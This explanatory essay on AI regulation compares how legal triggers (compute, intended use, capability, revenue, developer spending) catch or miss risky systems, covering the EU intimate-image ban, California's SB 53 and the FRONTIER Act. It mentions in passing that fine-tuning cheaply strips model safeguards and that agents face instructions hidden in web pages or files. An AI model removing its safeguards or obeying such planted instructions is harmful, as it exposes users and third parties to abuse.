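Triggers based on data, use, capability and compute each miss different systems, so legislators often combine them. A rule can apply when either of two triggers is present or only when both are, or it can use one trigger to screen systems and another to decide which of those it covers.

### What combining does to misses and false alarms

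Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 systems, of which 100 are harmful. It has two triggers, and each catches 70% of the harmful systems and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. (All the rates in this example are invented.) If the triggers make their errors independently, the results are:

Either suffices, harmful systems caught: 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 91%

Either suffices, harmless systems flagged: 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

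Both needed, harmful systems caught: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

Both needed, harmless systems flagged: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

The arithmetic for screening is the same as for requiring both triggers, because a system reaches the top tier only if it fails two checks. With screening, though, the second check can be slow and expensive, because the regulator runs it on far fewer systems. Suppose this thorough second check catches 90% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The screen sends it 70 harmful and 180 harmless systems, so the regulator runs 250 thorough tests instead of 1,000.

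| Rule | Harmful systems caught, out of 100 | Harmless systems flagged, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 70 | 180 |
| Either suffices | 91 | 324 |
| Both needed | 49 | 36 |
| Screen, then thorough test | 63 | 18 |

The thorough test can't catch the 30 harmful systems that the screen let through. A regulator worried about them can set the screen to flag more systems. If the screen caught 90% of harmful systems and flagged half of the harmless ones, the regulator would run 540 thorough tests and catch 81 harmful systems.

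All of this assumes that the triggers miss systems independently of each other, which is doubtful. If both triggers miss the same 30 harmful systems, the "either" rule catches only 70, no more than one trigger alone. If they never miss the same system, it catches all 100. Training compute and scores on capability tests tend to rise together, so a compute threshold and a general test may both miss a small model with one dangerous skill. A list of uses has much less in common with a compute threshold. The list covered the Dutch fraud scorer, which was far below the compute threshold, and missed the coding agent, which was above it. A regulator therefore gains more by adding a different kind of trigger than by adding a second measure of the same thing. But no combination of the four schemes would catch the small biological model, which escaped all of them.

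### The ban on intimate images

In 2026, the EU added a ban to the AI Act that combines use and capability. It covers systems that make or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include the ban. That winter, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit ordinary photographs to make women, and in some cases children, appear undressed. Legislators then added the ban, and in June 2026 the European Parliament approved the whole amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

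Under the final text from the European Union, a provider breaks the ban in either of two cases. In the first, making such images is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or capabilities, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The structure is:

Intended purpose OR (capability AND inadequate safeguards)

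A customer who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such images.

A rule based on intended purpose alone would have covered apps sold for undressing people but missed a general assistant like Grok. One based on capability alone would have covered Grok, but also most good image generators, including those that reliably refuse requests to undress people. The condition about safeguards exempts many of the generators that refuse and gives providers a reason to improve their filters.

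The hard part will be deciding which safeguards are adequate. The text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the images but gives no figure. A filter that stopped 99.9% of a million daily attempts would still let through 1,000 images a day. Models with public weights raise another difficulty, because anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards very cheaply, and did so even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are not public, so it is debatable whether such a change is a "significant technical modification".

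Legislators could use the same structure for other harms that general products cause even though they aren't sold for that purpose, such as those the US states attribute to companion chatbots. It would be harder to apply to chatbots, because an inspector can recognise a fake nude image but may need to read months of conversation to judge whether a chatbot has reinforced a delusion.

### A lower compute threshold for biology

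President Biden's executive order, since revoked, combined compute with data. It set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

This was sensible because specialist models need much less compute. By the 6ND rule, Evo 2's training compute was about 1/45 of the general threshold but about 22 times the biological one. The weak point was that the order applied the lower threshold only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer that trained one model on equal amounts of text and genetic sequences could have argued that the lower threshold didn't apply, even though the model might be more useful to a bioterrorist than one trained only on sequences.

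The order also relied on guessing the right threshold for a young field. Since it was in force for only 15 months, there is little evidence on whether 10^23 separated worrying biological models from harmless ones. Neither California nor New York adopted an equivalent lower threshold for biological models.

### Revenue as a second condition

California's SB 53 uses two triggers, compute and revenue, for its heavier duties. Any company that trains a model above the state's compute threshold is a "frontier developer". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, such a company becomes a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates also have annual gross revenues above $500 million. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework.

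The revenue test spares companies that would struggle with the paperwork, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a rich company to avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a company's revenue has little to do with what its models can do. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model above the threshold, and use it only for its own research. It would then have no revenue and no duty to publish a framework. Models used only internally are already the hardest for outsiders to see, and a revenue test can exempt their developers from the duties most relevant to those models.

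### The EU presumption and technological neutrality

The EU's rule on systemic risk may work more like an "either" rule in practice, though it looks like a screen followed by a decision because a provider above the compute threshold can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the Act expects such arguments to succeed only "exceptionally", while the Commission can designate a model below the threshold fairly easily. They infer that legislators worried more about misses than about false alarms.

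They object mainly to the Act having a fixed compute threshold. EU legislators try to write technologically neutral laws, which don't favour one technical design over another. The original proposal did this by regulating systems according to their context. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models and defined the most heavily regulated ones partly by how much arithmetic went into training them. A developer that distils a small model from a large one may therefore have fewer duties than one that trains a similar model from scratch, even if the small model inherits many of the large one's risks.

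Meyers and colleagues add that a numerical proxy leads companies and officials to spend their time working out whether a model is above the threshold instead of whether it is dangerous. They accept that the threshold was useful for getting the rules started, but expect it to matter less as the Commission gains experience. They think few enough companies are involved for officials to examine each one properly.

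They mention the number of users as an alternative simple threshold, which is technologically neutral, easier to measure and harder to manipulate. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, but this suggestion doesn't obviously favour them, since both have very many users. A user threshold would suit a companion chatbot better than weapons-related risks, because more chatbot users means more people at risk, while one capable user can be enough to cause harm with a weapon. The number of users also isn't known until after release, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that developers of open models may never learn how many people use them.

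Neutrality has a drawback that Meyers and colleagues give less weight. The Act's neutral definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, has lasted better than its numerical threshold, but a company can't use the definition to calculate whether it must notify the Commission. A legislator can reduce this problem by putting the neutral test in the law and the threshold in secondary rules that are easy to change. The EU has roughly done this, though the Commission has yet to change the threshold.

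### Scores instead of tiers

Some researchers would rather measure systems on several scales than sort them into fixed tiers. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, propose three scales for AI systems that can act with some independence:

- Authority is how far the AI, and not a person, makes the decision.
- Autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention.
- Accountability is how responsibility for the results is divided, and whether people can contest them.

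A regulator would set thresholds on each scale and move them as evidence accumulates. Engin and Hand compare this to credit scoring, in which a bank measures every borrower the same way but lends more cautiously in a recession.

The approach deals well with gradual change. Suppose a hospital introduces software that only advises doctors. At first they overrule it in 20% of cases, and two years later in 1%. The software's declared purpose is the same, but it now makes most of the decisions in practice. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often doctors overrule such software and strengthen oversight when the rate falls. A low rate may only mean that the software has improved, but it is a good reason to investigate. A similar measure could have alerted the employer whose recruiters gradually began to let an office assistant compare candidates.

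GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, already uses scores to manage AI agents. In its *For AI Developers*, a guide to its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, a team lists what its system can do, such as searching the web or running code. The team then lists what could go wrong with each ability and scores each risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. Risks above a cut-off need controls, such as filters on incoming text.

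The guide's example is a fact-checking system with six agents. The team scored 35 risks and set a cut-off of 9 (3 × 3). Six risks exceeded it. Four of these involved hostile input, such as instructions hidden in web pages or files, and the other two involved invented facts and unreliable sources. These results are much more useful to the team than a label like "medium risk" because they show which part of the system to fix.

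The example also shows two weaknesses of scoring. First, the method can drop a disaster because it is improbable. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores only 5 and falls below the cut-off, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 scores 12. A severity-first method avoids this problem. Second, the organisation sets its own cut-off, so it can choose one that leaves it with little to do.

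An average can also hide one dangerously high score. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), an unrelated scheme with a similar name, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s would average 14/12, or about 1.2, and look safe. The framework therefore also considers the highest score, much as the high-water mark does in US federal security ratings. It then converts the result back into a risk tier, because an organisation has to decide whether a control is required.

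The usual objection to scores is that they are harder to enforce than fixed categories. A company can check whether it sells a CV ranker, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether the product's authority score is 6 or 7. The company will dispute the score if a fine depends on it, and it won't know whether the threshold will move. Engin and Hand reply that companies would have a different kind of certainty, since they would know the scales, the current thresholds and the process for changing them. Engin and Hand admit that nobody has yet developed validated measures of authority, autonomy or accountability, but regard this as a matter of refinement.

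The comparison with credit scoring suggests a larger problem. Banks can check their scores against millions of loans that people did or didn't repay, and a bank that sets its threshold badly loses its own money. A regulator of AI agents has few recorded failures to check a score against. Until that changes, scores are better suited to managing a system inside an organisation than to deciding who has broken the law. Engin and Hand suggest keeping the EU's tiers, which could set the minimum requirements while scores guide the amount of oversight within each tier.

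### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main trigger for frontier AI regulation should be a characteristic of the developer rather than of a model or its use. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

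Proponents of regulating the developer start from dangers that don't belong to any one model, which rules about individual models don't cover well. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews safety. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below every compute threshold. Or it might own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and another that knows dangerous biology, which together are riskier than either alone.

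Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers keep updating, monitoring and defending their models after release. Regulators approve each drug separately because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

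Regulating the developer also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any new abilities it has found, and separately before any decision likely to increase its models' abilities substantially. The same reporting would apply whether the developer called the result a new model, an update or a feature.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that duties should not depend on dangerous abilities, because a developer that finds one takes on more work and so has a reason not to look. A spending trigger avoids this problem, since the developer is covered whatever its tests show. This is a strong argument against using capability thresholds to decide which developers a law covers, but a weaker one against using them to decide which safeguards an already covered developer must adopt.

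Companies might split their spending between subsidiaries to avoid regulation. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labour law by treating companies under common control as one. It would also be easy to notice, since there are perhaps five to ten US companies at the frontier.

A more serious objection is that the approach misses dangerous models from smaller developers. Bommasani and colleagues warned against general company-level thresholds for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also noted that measures like staff numbers could cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those companies but still miss the small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, their approach would be necessary but not sufficient,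 and that they have no very good answer for the risks it leaves uncovered. They suggest investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

They also didn't intend the approach to replace rules on narrow systems. A $1 billion trigger would not cover the welfare agency, the maker of the CV ranker or the university with the biological model. It would cover the developer of an internal frontier model more directly than any of the four schemes would, because it applies whether or not the model reaches the market.

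### The federal proposals of 2026

The leading proposal in the US House combines a model trigger with a developer trigger. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts those developers into tiers by size. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) gives the size limits for the two higher tiers.

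| Rule or proposal | Model test | Developer test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, safety framework | Above 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
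| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | More than $1 billion in AI research spending in a year |

According to PolicyRisk, the bill looks at revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. If it uses the total for the whole period, a company could reach the large tier by spending an average of $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organisations for continuing assessments, and that officials could adjust the thresholds by rule. This power to adjust thresholds would make the law easier to keep up to date than California's.

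The bill applies only when all its conditions are met, so it will probably err by covering too little. It improves on SB 53 by setting the revenue test at $50 million, but a well-funded laboratory with no product would still escape the higher tiers. It also addresses only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Thousands of separate injuries to users of a companion chatbot would not count.

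Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by what it can do, and the definition can cover several models working together, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The government would get access to test covered models but couldn't block a release or order a fix. These limited powers suit a capability trigger, because a model covered by mistake would face an unnecessary test rather than a ban. But a developer may not know that its model is covered until someone has tested it.

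A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in October used a threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Training a model above 10^25 still costs far more than most start-ups can afford, but Epoch AI had already listed 33 such models by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts more than 100 by the end of 2028. A threshold at that level would need regular increases or a second condition, such as the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

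None of these proposals had become law by early December. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had passed over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. If so, developers were subject to a classification with no published trigger, which is harder to plan for than even a badly chosen numerical threshold.

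### Duplicated duties

Each added trigger can bring another set of duties for the same product. A European public body that uses AI to assess benefit claims may need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. In both, the body must describe who could be harmed and how it will prevent that harm. The AI system's provider may also have to meet cybersecurity requirements under two laws.

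The 2026 amendment removes some of this repetition. In its rights assessment, the public body can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For AI in products such as medical devices, the existing product assessment also covers the AI requirements, so the provider doesn't need a second procedure.

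These changes keep every trigger and merge the paperwork that follows. That is generally a better way to reduce costs than removing a trigger, because it doesn't create new misses. It works only where the two laws require the same thing. For example, a data protection assessment may show that an agency handles applicants' income records lawfully without showing whether its software wrongly rejects applicants.

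### Gaps between the layers

Layers can also leave gaps, because lawmakers writing one set of rules may assume that another set applies. Meyers and colleagues describe a gap in the EU's rules on serious incidents. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot on another developer's model. The chatbot isn't high-risk, and the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. If a user dies after following the chatbot's advice, the company may have to alert the authorities under general product rules, if it has reason to think that the chatbot is dangerous. The model's developer has no specific duty under the Act to report the death or help prevent another one.

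Even when a model poses systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents to the authorities but has no specific duty to warn other companies that have built products on the same model. Those companies don't have to tell the developer about incidents in their own products, so each side may have only part of the explanation. Meyers and colleagues recommend that everyone in the chain, whatever their formal role, share the information others need to fix a problem.

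American proposals could open a different gap. A draft federal bill from June focused on the developers of frontier models and did not directly cover most companies that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). That is reasonable if state laws continue to cover uses such as hiring. But the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If Congress overrode state laws on the use of AI while regulating only frontier developers, the one AI law that applied to the employer using the CV ranker could cease to apply.

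A duty to report incidents can narrow such gaps because it doesn't have to depend on a tier. Bommasani and colleagues favour a system in which developers must report certain harms and users may report them voluntarily. Regulators wouldn't need to predict every kind of harm, and a company with no incidents would have little to do. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow definition of an incident, so that trivial reports don't bury the important ones.

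Such a system would have given regulators a way to learn about the companion chatbot, which no existing list or threshold was designed to cover. It would do less for the biological model, because the first reportable incident might be the disaster itself. People also may not report incidents even when required to, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in medicine. Regulators can't rely on a company to report a harm it has hidden, so they would still need complaints from users and the power to investigate.
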